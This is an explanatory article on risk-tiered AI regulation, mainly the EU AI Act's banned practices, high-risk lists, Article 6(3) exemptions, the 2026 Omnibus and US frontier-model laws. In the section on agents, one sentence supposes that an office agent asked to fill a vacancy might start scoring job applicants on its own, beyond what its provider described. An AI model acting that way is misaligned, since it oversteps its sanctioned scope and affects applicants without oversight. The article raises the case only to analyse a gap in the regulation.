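# Risk-Tiered Regulation of AI: Which Systems Fall Under Mandatory Oversight, and Who Checks Them

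## What risk tiers are and how a tiered law works

Risk-tiered regulation of artificial intelligence sorts AI systems, AI models or the companies that build them into classes called risk tiers. Everything in a tier carries the same duties, and lawmakers attach heavier duties to the tiers they judge more dangerous. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The top tier consists of practices that nobody may sell or use in the EU, such as social scoring. The bottom tier includes ordinary programs like spam filters, whose makers have almost no duties under the Act beyond a general one to support AI literacy among their staff.

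*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by statistical tests, describes risk-based regulation as the dominant approach to governing AI worldwide, but notes that no major framework yet defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. Lawmakers in the EU, Canada and several US states have drawn their risk tiers quite differently, and their choices determine which systems get outside review.

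### Risk as lawmakers use the word

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This definition, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page on the Act, resembles those in European product-safety law. Assessors can combine the two factors in different ways and reach different results. Suppose a tool that handles refund requests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm worth 10 points on an assessor's scale, while a tool that helps to steer a surgical robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a harm worth 1,000 points. Multiplying probability by severity gives both tools a score of 0.01, but an assessor who looks at severity first will still put the surgical tool in a higher tier.

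In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) read the Act as taking this severity-first approach. They also point out that a probability means little unless we know which event it covers. For example, a tool may have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error per decision, but an agency that uses it for 100,000 decisions a year should expect about ten errors. They report that the European Commission did not present a method for calculating risk in either its 2021 impact assessment or its 2025 guidelines.

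Severity is even harder to measure, because the harms include harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Some legal scholars hold that measuring the value of a right is a contradiction in terms. Gasiola et al. answer that the Act's tiers come from a weighing process in which measurement is only one part. Lawmakers first weigh the possible harm against the system's purpose. For example, an employer may use AI to infer workers' emotions only for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion is the same whatever the purpose. Lawmakers then choose a proportionate response. They can ban the system to avoid the risk, impose requirements to reduce it, or leave the system alone and accept it. This account is persuasive about how legislators drew the lines, but it is less helpful to a company that has to work out where its own product falls.

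Most duties in a tiered law apply before anyone is harmed. Lawyers call such duties *ex ante*, and Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, traces the Act's *ex ante* duties to the principles of precaution and proportionality. Under liability law, by contrast, a court decides whether a company must pay after someone has suffered a loss and sued.

### The four steps

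Software that sorts job applications shows how a tiered law works. The law mostly addresses two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the software, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the software, and in this example is the employer.

The first step is to establish whether the software is AI in the legal sense, because software outside the definition has no tier. Under the AI Act, an AI system is machine-based, works with some autonomy, and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act says only that a system "may" adapt after release, so a program that never changes once sold can still qualify. A program that has learned to sort job applications from past hiring decisions clearly qualifies. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) proposes avoiding the problem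 of defining AI by basing a law's scope on the factors that make a system risky.

The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so the sorter starts out in the high-risk tier. Providers may sell systems in this tier but must meet the heaviest duties. The sorter's provider must manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows before sale that the system meets the legal requirements.

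The last step is the check, which the provider may carry out itself. In some cases, a notified body carries it out. This is an outside organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products. Public authorities can also inspect systems already on sale.

Much of the argument about tiered laws is over who takes each of these steps. EU legislators wrote the list of high-risk uses, but the provider declares its system's intended purpose, and the tier depends on that purpose. Under certain conditions, the provider may also argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company that measures its own risk chooses measurements that put it in a lower tier.

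### Classifying a use, a model or a developer

The CV sorter is easy to classify because it has one use, but a large language model has no specific purpose. The same model can power a recipe assistant in the lowest tier and a CV sorter in the high-risk tier, and the company that trained it may not know about either. A law that classifies only uses puts the duties on the firm that built the recipe assistant or the sorter, and that firm often cannot inspect the underlying model.

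The EU therefore runs two schemes side by side. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and other firms can build it into many different systems. The top tier for these models covers those with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

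Classifying the model catches a danger before it spreads into hundreds of products, but doesn't account for where people will use the model. A model that is harmless in a recipe assistant may do damage in a benefits office, yet its tier will be the same in both.

California, New York and Illinois also base duties on the company. Their heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's bill originally covered models that passed the same compute threshold and had cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but the final version adopted California's two classes of developer, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Regulating the company allows for duties that make no sense for a model or a use,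 such as protecting employees who report dangers. But revenue measures what a firm can afford, so a small firm can build something dangerous without facing the heaviest duties.

### Why tiers, and what else lawmakers could do

The usual argument for tiers is that they keep the regulatory burden proportionate to risk. By placing heavy duties on a few systems, a law can place light ones on the rest. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) describes the aim as proportionality and draws on earlier work by Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, two scholars of regulation.

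A more practical argument is that no authority has enough staff to inspect every piece of software, so it makes sense to send inspectors where harm is most likely. Staff are scarce in Europe. When EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, one reason they gave was that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. In the same legislation, they urged the Commission to give its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, enough permanent staff. Both arguments depend on systems being sorted into the right tiers. If the harm comes from systems in a low tier, the law sends inspectors to the wrong place.

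Lawmakers could instead impose the same duties on everyone. Nobody would have to sort systems into tiers, and no company would gain by describing its product as harmless. But if the duties were strict enough for surgical robots, makers of spam filters would have to do the same paperwork, and lighter duties would do little to protect surgical patients. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government, suggested in 2019 that a European law on algorithms might need to be more flexible and better adapted to risk than existing data protection law.

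Liability alone would need no tiers either. Courts would deal with harms after they happened, and companies would take care so that they could avoid paying damages. But Initiative D21, a German non-profit network concerned with digital society, explained in a paper from around 2019 that people wronged by an automated decision can get compensation only if somebody breached a duty, and that complex systems with many contributors make it hard to establish who caused what. A tiered law can support liability claims by listing duties for high-risk systems that a court can find a company has breached.

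Judging by recent practice, the strongest alternative to a tiered law is regulation by sector, in which existing regulators of products such as cars or medicines add rules for the AI inside them. These regulators know the products, and manufacturers follow one set of rules. The EU moved partly in this direction in 2026, when it exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Sector rules work poorly for AI that belongs to no sector, such as general-purpose models.

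### From product safety to the AI Act

Gasiola and colleagues trace the concept of risk in EU law to rules on environmental, health and safety hazards, from which it spread to rules on new technologies. The clearest precedent for tiers is medical devices, which European law sorts by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a wheelchair (class I) can declare that its own product conforms, but a notified body must examine a pacemaker (class III). The AI Act adopted much of this system, including the conformity assessment and the CE mark that manufacturers put on compliant products.

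The pyramid first appeared in roughly its present form in Germany. The federal government set up the Data Ethics Commission in July 2018, and in its October 2019 opinion the commission recommended ranking algorithmic systems by "criticality", based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Severity would depend on factors such as the rights at stake and the number of people affected. Likelihood would depend partly on how large a role the algorithm played in the decision and whether anyone could reverse the result.

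The commission proposed five levels:

| Level | Potential for harm | What the commission proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, a published risk assessment, checks after release |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Possibly a licence before release |
| 4 | Serious | Closer oversight, possibly through a live link between the system and the regulator |
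| 5 | Untenable | Complete or partial ban |

It also called for an EU regulation along these lines, with further rules for individual sectors. Fortune (2019) remarked that German ideas about data tend to end up in European law, as they had with privacy.

Eighteen months later, on 21 April 2021, the European Commission published its proposal for an AI Act. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), the proposal distinguished unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk, and made the high-risk tier depend on a system's intended purpose. It resembled the German scheme but relied on lists of uses and products, whereas the Data Ethics Commission had wanted one set of criteria that assessors could apply to any algorithmic system. Lists are quicker to apply and give more predictable results, but they omit anything their drafters did not foresee. The Parliament and the member states' governments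 then added the chapter on general-purpose models, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### The EU's four levels and their timetable

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk:** nine banned practices, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- **High risk:** systems that the provider may sell once they meet the Act's requirements, such as CV-sorting software and AI in robot-assisted surgery.
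- **Limited risk:** systems that carry duties of transparency, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal or no risk:** everything else.

Gasiola and his co-authors count only three risk levels, because some legal scholars deny that limited risk is a separate level. These scholars have a point, since a system that recognises emotions can be high-risk and also carry a duty to notify the people it observes. That could not happen if each system belonged to only one level. General-purpose models fall outside the four levels and are regulated separately.

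The duties take effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU moved several of the dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the AI Omnibus. Legislators said they did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, signed the regulation on 8 July 2026. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The Parliament's own research service dates its adoption to 29 May, but the published text records votes and decisions in June.

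Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The schedule for other parts of the Act did not change, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cautions companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause. The Omnibus also expanded the Act's bans, which since 2 December 2026 have covered AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

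For now, though, the high-risk tier, which takes up most of the Act, imposes no duties on providers. The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

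The American frontier laws are newer. California's governor signed its law on 29 September 2025, and, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law's requirements for disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection come first, and the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits follow a year later.

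| Regime | What it classifies | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systems | The intended use of a system, or the product it belongs to | Bans: 2 February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026. Transparency: 2 August 2026. High-risk uses: 2 December 2027. High-risk products: 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model, by its capabilities | Duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement: 2 August 2026 |
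| California, SB 53 | The developer, by training compute and revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, by training compute and revenue | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, by training compute and revenue | 1 January 2027. Frameworks and audits: 1 January 2028 |
| Colorado, AI Act | The part a system plays in a decision about a person | Was due on 30 June 2026 before the state replaced it with SB 26-189 |
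| Canada, federal directive on automated decisions | A government system, by its score on a questionnaire | In effect since 2019 |

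## Classification by intended use: the EU's lists

Under the EU AI Act, a provider determines its system's tier by comparing the system's intended use with lists in the law. Article 5 lists banned practices. The high-risk tier has two lists, Annex I for regulated products and Annex III for sensitive uses such as recruitment. Article 50 adds transparency duties for certain functions, whatever the system's tier. One possible test case is a CV-ranking tool that compares applications with a job description and shows a recruiter the five best candidates.

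The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are the best indication of how authorities will read the high-risk lists. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines, but the draft came out on 19 May. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. None seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

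### Banned practices

The provider starts with the bans in Article 5, because a banned system stays unlawful even if it is also on a high-risk list, whatever safeguards the provider adds. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the article's current wording, which has ten points. The European Commission counts nine practices because it treats the two that legislators added in 2026 as one.

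| Practice | Limits of the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Covers only techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting age, disability or social and economic hardship | Same conditions |
| Social scoring | Covers only scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to the behaviour |
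| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping faces to build recognition databases | Covers only untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses remain legal |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired datasets remains legal |
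| Live biometric identification in public places by police | Police may still search for certain victims and missing people, avert imminent threats and find suspects in serious crimes |
| Intimate images, video or audio of real people without their consent (2026) | Covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people |
| Child sexual abuse material (2026) | National law may provide defences |

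Most of these bans are narrow, and several of the technologies are classified as high-risk, the next tier down, in uses the bans don't cover. These include emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools, and police tools that predict reoffending from more than a personality profile.

According to the recitals to the AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators introduced the 2026 bans in response to the spread of "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. But the bans also cover general image generators. A provider may not sell a generator without reasonable safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make nudified images of people with it, without significant technical changes. The recitals suggest safeguards such as training the model to refuse and filtering its output. An image generator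 can therefore be illegal because its filters are poor, even if its provider never intended or advertised the abuse. Using the same generator to make lawful pictures is not an offence.

Article 5 does not ban ranking CVs, so the CV-ranking tool passes this step. It would fail if the provider added a feature that inferred applicants' race or religion from their photographs.

### AI in regulated products

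Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the existing EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment before sale. The Annex I laws cover toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things.

A component can count as a safety component in two ways. The provider may intend it to prevent or reduce danger, as with a vision system that stops a factory robot when a person enters its cell. Or its failure may endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. The European Commission illustrates the second test with household gas appliances. AI that adjusts combustion to save energy has no safety purpose but is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. AI that learns a family's routine and sets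 the heating to match is not, because a fault would cause only discomfort or a higher bill. The Commission notes that providers have less control over the second test, which depends on how the product can fail.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the outside assessor if it follows official technical standards, but the Commission considers the AI in that product high-risk even when the manufacturer takes this option.

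In the Omnibus, legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component because they feared the old one would cover too much. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Legislators also excluded products that need an outside assessment solely for reasons such as radio interference, which helps makers of wireless household gadgets. The Commission's draft predates the Omnibus's final text and will need some updating, for instance on machinery.

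No law in Annex I covers recruitment software, so the provider of the CV-ranking tool moves on to Annex III.

### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III lists 25 uses in eight areas:

| Area | High-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification; sorting people by sensitive attributes; emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
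| Education | Admission; evaluation of learning; choice of a suitable level of education; detection of cheating in tests |
| Employment | Recruitment and selection; decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal; allocation of tasks by behaviour or personality; monitoring |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits; individuals' creditworthiness; risk and pricing in life and health insurance; emergency calls and dispatch |
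| Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim; polygraphs; reliability of evidence; risk of offending; profiling in investigations |
| Migration and borders | Polygraphs; risk assessment of travellers and migrants; help with asylum, visa and residence applications; identification of people |
| Justice and democracy | Help for judges and in dispute resolution; influence on elections and referendums |

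A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its purpose matches a listed use. The insurance entry covers life and health policies, so AI that prices car insurance falls outside it. A bank's tool for scoring individuals' credit is high-risk, but a tool that scores companies from their balance sheets is not. The European Commission takes the same view of a tool that checks the finances of a business owner who is backing the company's loan.

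The Commission interprets the employment entries broadly. The recruitment entry includes AI that decides which social media users see a job advertisement, because recruitment begins before anyone applies. Dismissal includes permanently suspending a worker's account on a gig platform, and a failure to promote someone can count as a decision. But the decision must be important enough to affect the terms of the job. Software that refuses leave requests meets this standard, while software that assigns desks or sets lunch breaks within a shift does not.

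The CV-ranking tool is clearly on the list. The Commission's draft describes almost the same product, a matching tool that gives recruiters a "top 5", and places it in the high-risk tier even though recruiters can override the ranking. Human involvement does not affect whether a use is listed, but it can matter under Article 6(3), which lets a provider exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption, and a tool that ranks candidates normally profiles them.

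### Transparency duties

Article 50 attaches duties to what a system does, and they apply alongside any high-risk duties. Most have applied since 2 August 2026:

- Providers of chatbots and other systems that interact with people must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that other software can detect it. Providers of generators already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
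- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must tell the people exposed to it.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They need not label the text if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

These duties have exceptions for criminal investigations, and artists may disclose a deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work. According to the law firm COBALT, the Commission has published guidelines on the duties, and a voluntary code covers the marking of AI-generated content.

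The CV-ranking tool neither talks to applicants nor produces content for them, so Article 50 adds no duties. If its provider adds an animated interviewer that questions applicants and scores their answers, applicants must be told that the interviewer is a machine. That duty already applies. The tool is also high-risk, but the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. Until then, the high-risk rules do not require the provider to examine the tool's scores for bias.

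### How the stated purpose decides the tier

The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. Authorities look for it in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. The provider therefore writes most of the evidence on which authorities will judge its classification. In the Commission's draft, matching and sorting software of much the same kind ends up in different tiers:

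| Intended purpose | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank applicants for a recruiter | High-risk |
| Match jobseekers with vacancies for an employment agency | High-risk |
| Rank self-employed workers for customers of an online platform | High-risk |
| Organise information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | On the list, but exempt |
| Recommend vacancies to a jobseeker, who alone sees the results | Not on the list |
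| Suggest improvements to a candidate's own CV | Not on the list |

The agency and the jobseeker could be using the same code, but the Commission treats the jobseeker's tool more leniently because the jobseeker starts and controls the search, outside the employer's recruitment process. This is reasonable for a tool that someone uses once or twice, but less convincing for a popular job-search app, which could steer women away from well-paid vacancies just as targeted job advertisements could. The Commission puts those advertisements in the high-risk tier.

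A provider cannot keep a system out of the high-risk tier with a disclaimer alone. The European Commission would disregard a line in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. Any limits must be clear, specific and consistent across all the provider's material. If the maker of the CV-ranking tool renamed it a "document organiser" but kept demonstrating it to recruiters on job applications, the tool would stay in the high-risk tier.

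### Assistants and agents with no single purpose

For a general-purpose assistant, the Commission again looks at how the provider presents it. If the provider describes the assistant as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will count those uses as part of its purpose and treat the assistant as high-risk, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

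Taken literally, the Commission's reading would put any assistant advertised for "all your office work" in the high-risk tier. Providers can avoid that result by excluding the listed uses wherever they describe the product. They might also challenge the reading in court. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, yet the Commission relies partly on what is foreseeable to decide what that purpose includes.

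Suppose a provider consistently excludes recruitment from its assistant's intended uses, but an employer ranks CVs with the assistant anyway. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer would then have to test and document a system it did not build. In the Omnibus, legislators required original providers to help in such cases by supplying documentation, information on known weaknesses and technical access. But they exempted any provider that has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Excluding recruitment can thus keep the provider's assistant out of the high-risk tier and free the provider from having to help the employer. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will need to explain whether typing a request into an assistant is enough to change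 its purpose.

Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often use other software, create a further problem because a provider could divide a high-risk function into parts that look harmless. One component might extract work histories from CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third invite candidates to interview. The European Commission would judge these components together as one system if their combined purpose or output materially influences a decision about an individual. It explicitly applies this rule to agents. Exemptions for single components then no longer apply. A component stays outside the combined system only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision.

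This rule should stop providers from splitting up a system to avoid the tier, but it does less about combinations that nobody planned. An office agent told to fill a vacancy may start scoring applicants on its own, with tools that its provider never described as a set. The provider has to classify the agent before putting it on the market, and so before anyone has given it that task. Legislators left Annex III unchanged in the Omnibus, although they included agentic AI in a new list of technologies that notified bodies can apply to assess.

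### Systems that change after sale

A tier based on purpose does not change just because a system becomes more capable. An assistant in the lowest tier stays there even if it becomes much better at persuading people. If the provider of the CV-ranking tool replaces its language model, the rankings may change completely, but the tool remains high-risk. The provider must repeat the conformity assessment only if the change is a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and changes within that description do not count as substantial.

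An update changes a program's tier if it adds a listed function. The Commission gives the example of a program that writes job descriptions. It is exempt from the high-risk tier as long as a recruiter specifies the tasks and qualifications, but it becomes high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself or starts scoring CVs against the description it wrote. A software company could make this change in a routine update, so it needs to check the program's classification whenever it adds a feature.

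### Harmful uses on no list

Annex III is exhaustive, so a stand-alone system is not high-risk if its use is not on the list, however much harm it does. The list omits private landlords' tools for choosing tenants, unless they work by scoring applicants' creditworthiness. It includes hiring tools, although a family that cannot find a home may suffer as much as a person who does not get a job.

Companion chatbots, which companies sell to lonely people as friends, are missing too. Article 50 requires the provider to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Article 5 bans the chatbot if it manipulates users or exploits their vulnerabilities in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. If the chatbot isn't banned, the Act requires little more than the Article 50 notice, although the provider of the underlying model may have separate duties.

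### How the lists can change

The Commission can fill some of these gaps by itself. Article 7 allows it to add or modify a use in Annex III by a delegated act, a legal instrument that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Tenant selection could arguably qualify as access to an essential private service. Companion chatbots fit none of the areas, and only the Parliament and the Council can add a new area or a new ban.

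Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria for comparing risks. Some concern the system itself: its purpose, how widely people use it, what data it processes, and whether it acts autonomously or a human can override it. The Commission must also consider the harm that such systems have already done or given people reason to fear, and how severe and widespread future harm could be. It must ask whether the people affected can opt out, whether they are in a weak position compared with the deployer, and how easily someone could reverse the result. It weighs all this against the system's benefits and the protection that existing EU law provides.

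Tenant selection looks risky by several of these criteria. Applicants need somewhere to live, the landlord has most of the power, and a wrongful refusal is hard to reverse once another family has moved in.

The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. It must review Annex III and the bans once a year. By 2 August 2028, it must also report on whether Annex III needs new areas.

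### Tiers without a measure of risk

Article 7 gives no scale or weights for the eleven criteria. Its only benchmark is the risk of the uses already on the list, and Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating that risk. The legal scholar Martin Ebers similarly argues that the tiers rest on an abstract judgement by lawmakers. The Act gives reasons why pricing life insurance is high-risk and pricing home insurance is not, but no figures.

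Legislators seem to have seen the problem. Article 112 requires the AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels, to guide future changes to the lists, but sets no deadline.

Defenders of fixed lists usually reply that they give legal certainty. A software company can find out whether recruitment tools are high-risk before it writes any code, and the answer is the same across the EU. The Commission adds that an exhaustive list spares most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens. Measuring each system's risk separately would require data on errors and harm, most of which do not exist until people start using the system. It would also give providers an opportunity for risk hacking.

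This is a good argument for having lists, but it does not justify the choice of entries. Legislators could publish the evidence for each entry and still keep the entries fixed. The lists are also less certain than they look. The Commission's draft runs to nearly 150 pages on Annex III alone and still leaves some common products undecided. The Commission writes that systems that analyse hiring data to predict which candidates will succeed "may or may not" fall within the employment entries, depending on how much they affect people's careers.

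## Who decides the tier: exemptions and self-classification

No authority confirms an AI system's tier before it goes on sale in the EU. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system whose use is listed in Annex III if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption frees both the provider and the deployers that buy the system from the high-risk duties. It does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

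### Four ways out of the high-risk tier

The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four conditions for exemption, and a system needs to meet only one. In its draft guidelines, the Commission treats these conditions as the whole test. The provider does not have to assess the system's risk separately, and a system that meets a condition can be exempt even if some risk remains. But the Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

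The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. A school may use AI to sort applications by the grade each child is applying for. An immigration office may use it to scan visa files, put documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. The same software loses the exemption if it scores documents, hides some or labels them "useful" and "less useful", because it then makes a judgement that the official would otherwise make.

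Under the second condition, the system improves work that a person has already completed. Once a caseworker has written a decision, software may tidy the language, flag contradictions or link each conclusion to the evidence for it, but it may not propose a substantially different decision. The Commission notes that legislators wrote "improve", not "review", and says an improvement must not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people concerned.

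The third condition covers systems that compare finished decisions with earlier ones. The Act's example is software that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading. This condition gives AI more influence than the others do, since a flagged anomaly can lead someone to change the result, so the Commission adds limits. The person must finish the assessment before the software is applied, and the software may not derive criteria from past decisions and propose its own assessment. Anyone who reconsiders the decision must re-examine the evidence behind it as well as the software's output.

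The fourth condition is that the system only prepares for an assessment. A benefits office may use AI that finds the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, since these are general information. If the software recommends what to do in a particular case, it is taking part in the assessment rather than preparing for it.

Search tools can be hard to classify. The Act's recitals list searching as a preparatory task, and the Commission would exempt a database that lets recruiters search CVs. But search results come in some order, and a recruiter who reads only the first page is in effect using a ranking. A tool that sorts results by date is probably exempt, but one that sorts them by "relevance" to the vacancy is close to a high-risk CV-ranking tool.

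### Profiling ends the exemption

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability, economic situation or performance at work. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or a judgement. A customs tool that uses container numbers, routes and payment methods to decide which consignments to inspect does not profile people, because it evaluates goods.

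The profiling rule applies no matter whom the system evaluates. The European Commission describes a tool that compares a company's hiring decisions with its past practice and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool could meet the third condition, but it stays in the high-risk tier because it profiles the recruiters. This makes the third condition awkward to use, because software that finds anomalies in a teacher's grading comes close to evaluating the teacher's performance at work. Its provider would have to show that it examines the grades without assessing the teacher.

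Many of the uses in Annex III involve evaluating people, such as credit scoring, recruitment and predicting reoffending. The profiling rule keeps the main products in these areas in the high-risk tier, so the exemption mostly covers supporting clerical software.

### The written assessment and how an authority can overrule it

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale. According to the Commission's draft, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why its use is on the list, state which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile anyone. The draft does not require test results, error rates or evidence of how deployers use the system. This is consistent with the conditions, which concern the system's task and not its measured risk, but it lets a provider justify an exemption without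 any data. The provider keeps the document and hands it over only if an authority asks.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, can overrule the provider. According to the text of Article 80 on activeMind.legal's *Article 80* page, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate it against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, but because the authority must use them, they carry considerable weight in any dispute it decides. If it finds the system high-risk, it must promptly require the provider to bring the system into compliance. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 80* page, the authority also informs the Commission and other member states if the system is in use outside the authority's country, and takes provisional measures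 if the provider does not comply.

Fines depend partly on the provider's motive. Under the Commission's draft, an authority can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake can expect an order to correct it first, and a fine if it ignores the order.

In the Omnibus, the European Union gave the AI Office, rather than national authorities, sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include many office assistants. A national authority that suspects such a system has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The AI Office can also act on complaints, order companies to give it access to their systems and inspect their premises.

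None of this has had much chance to work. Authorities can use the procedure from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80* page, but the high-risk duties that providers could avoid through an exemption don't begin until December 2027.

### What remains of registration

The original Act required providers to register exempted systems in a public EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this duty, arguing that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk and that authorities could still ask for the written assessment. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the change in a joint opinion in January 2026. They argued that it would make providers less accountable and tempt them to claim the exemption without good grounds.

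Legislators kept the duty but shortened the form. The recitals to the Omnibus call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", and the European Union left the articles on the exemption and its registration unchanged. It deleted two entries from the annex that lists what a provider must submit. The earlier wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, shows what they were:

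| Information about an exempted system | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Trade name and other identifying references | Required |
| Intended purpose | Required |
| Condition in Article 6(3) that the provider relies on | Required |
| Short summary of the grounds for the exemption | Deleted |
| Whether the system is on sale, withdrawn or recalled | Required |
| Member states in which it is available | Deleted |

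The summary of grounds was probably the most useful entry for anyone checking a provider's claim. Database readers will see that a company considers its hiring software "preparatory", but not why. An authority needs sufficient reason to open an evaluation, and a weak summary could have provided one. Without the list of member states, an authority cannot tell from the entry whether the product is on sale in its own country. Providers seem to save little, since they must still write a full explanation for their own files.

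The information left in the database is still useful. A written assessment helps an authority only if it knows the system exists, and the database shows which companies have claimed an exemption and for what purpose. An authority could pick entries at random and ask for the assessments. Deployers can also use the database, and the European Commission encourages them to look up a product's exemption before buying.

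Providers that decide their product is not listed in Annex III need not register it in the database or write an assessment. A company that wants to avoid attention may therefore do better to describe its product's purpose as something outside Annex III than to claim an exemption for a listed use.

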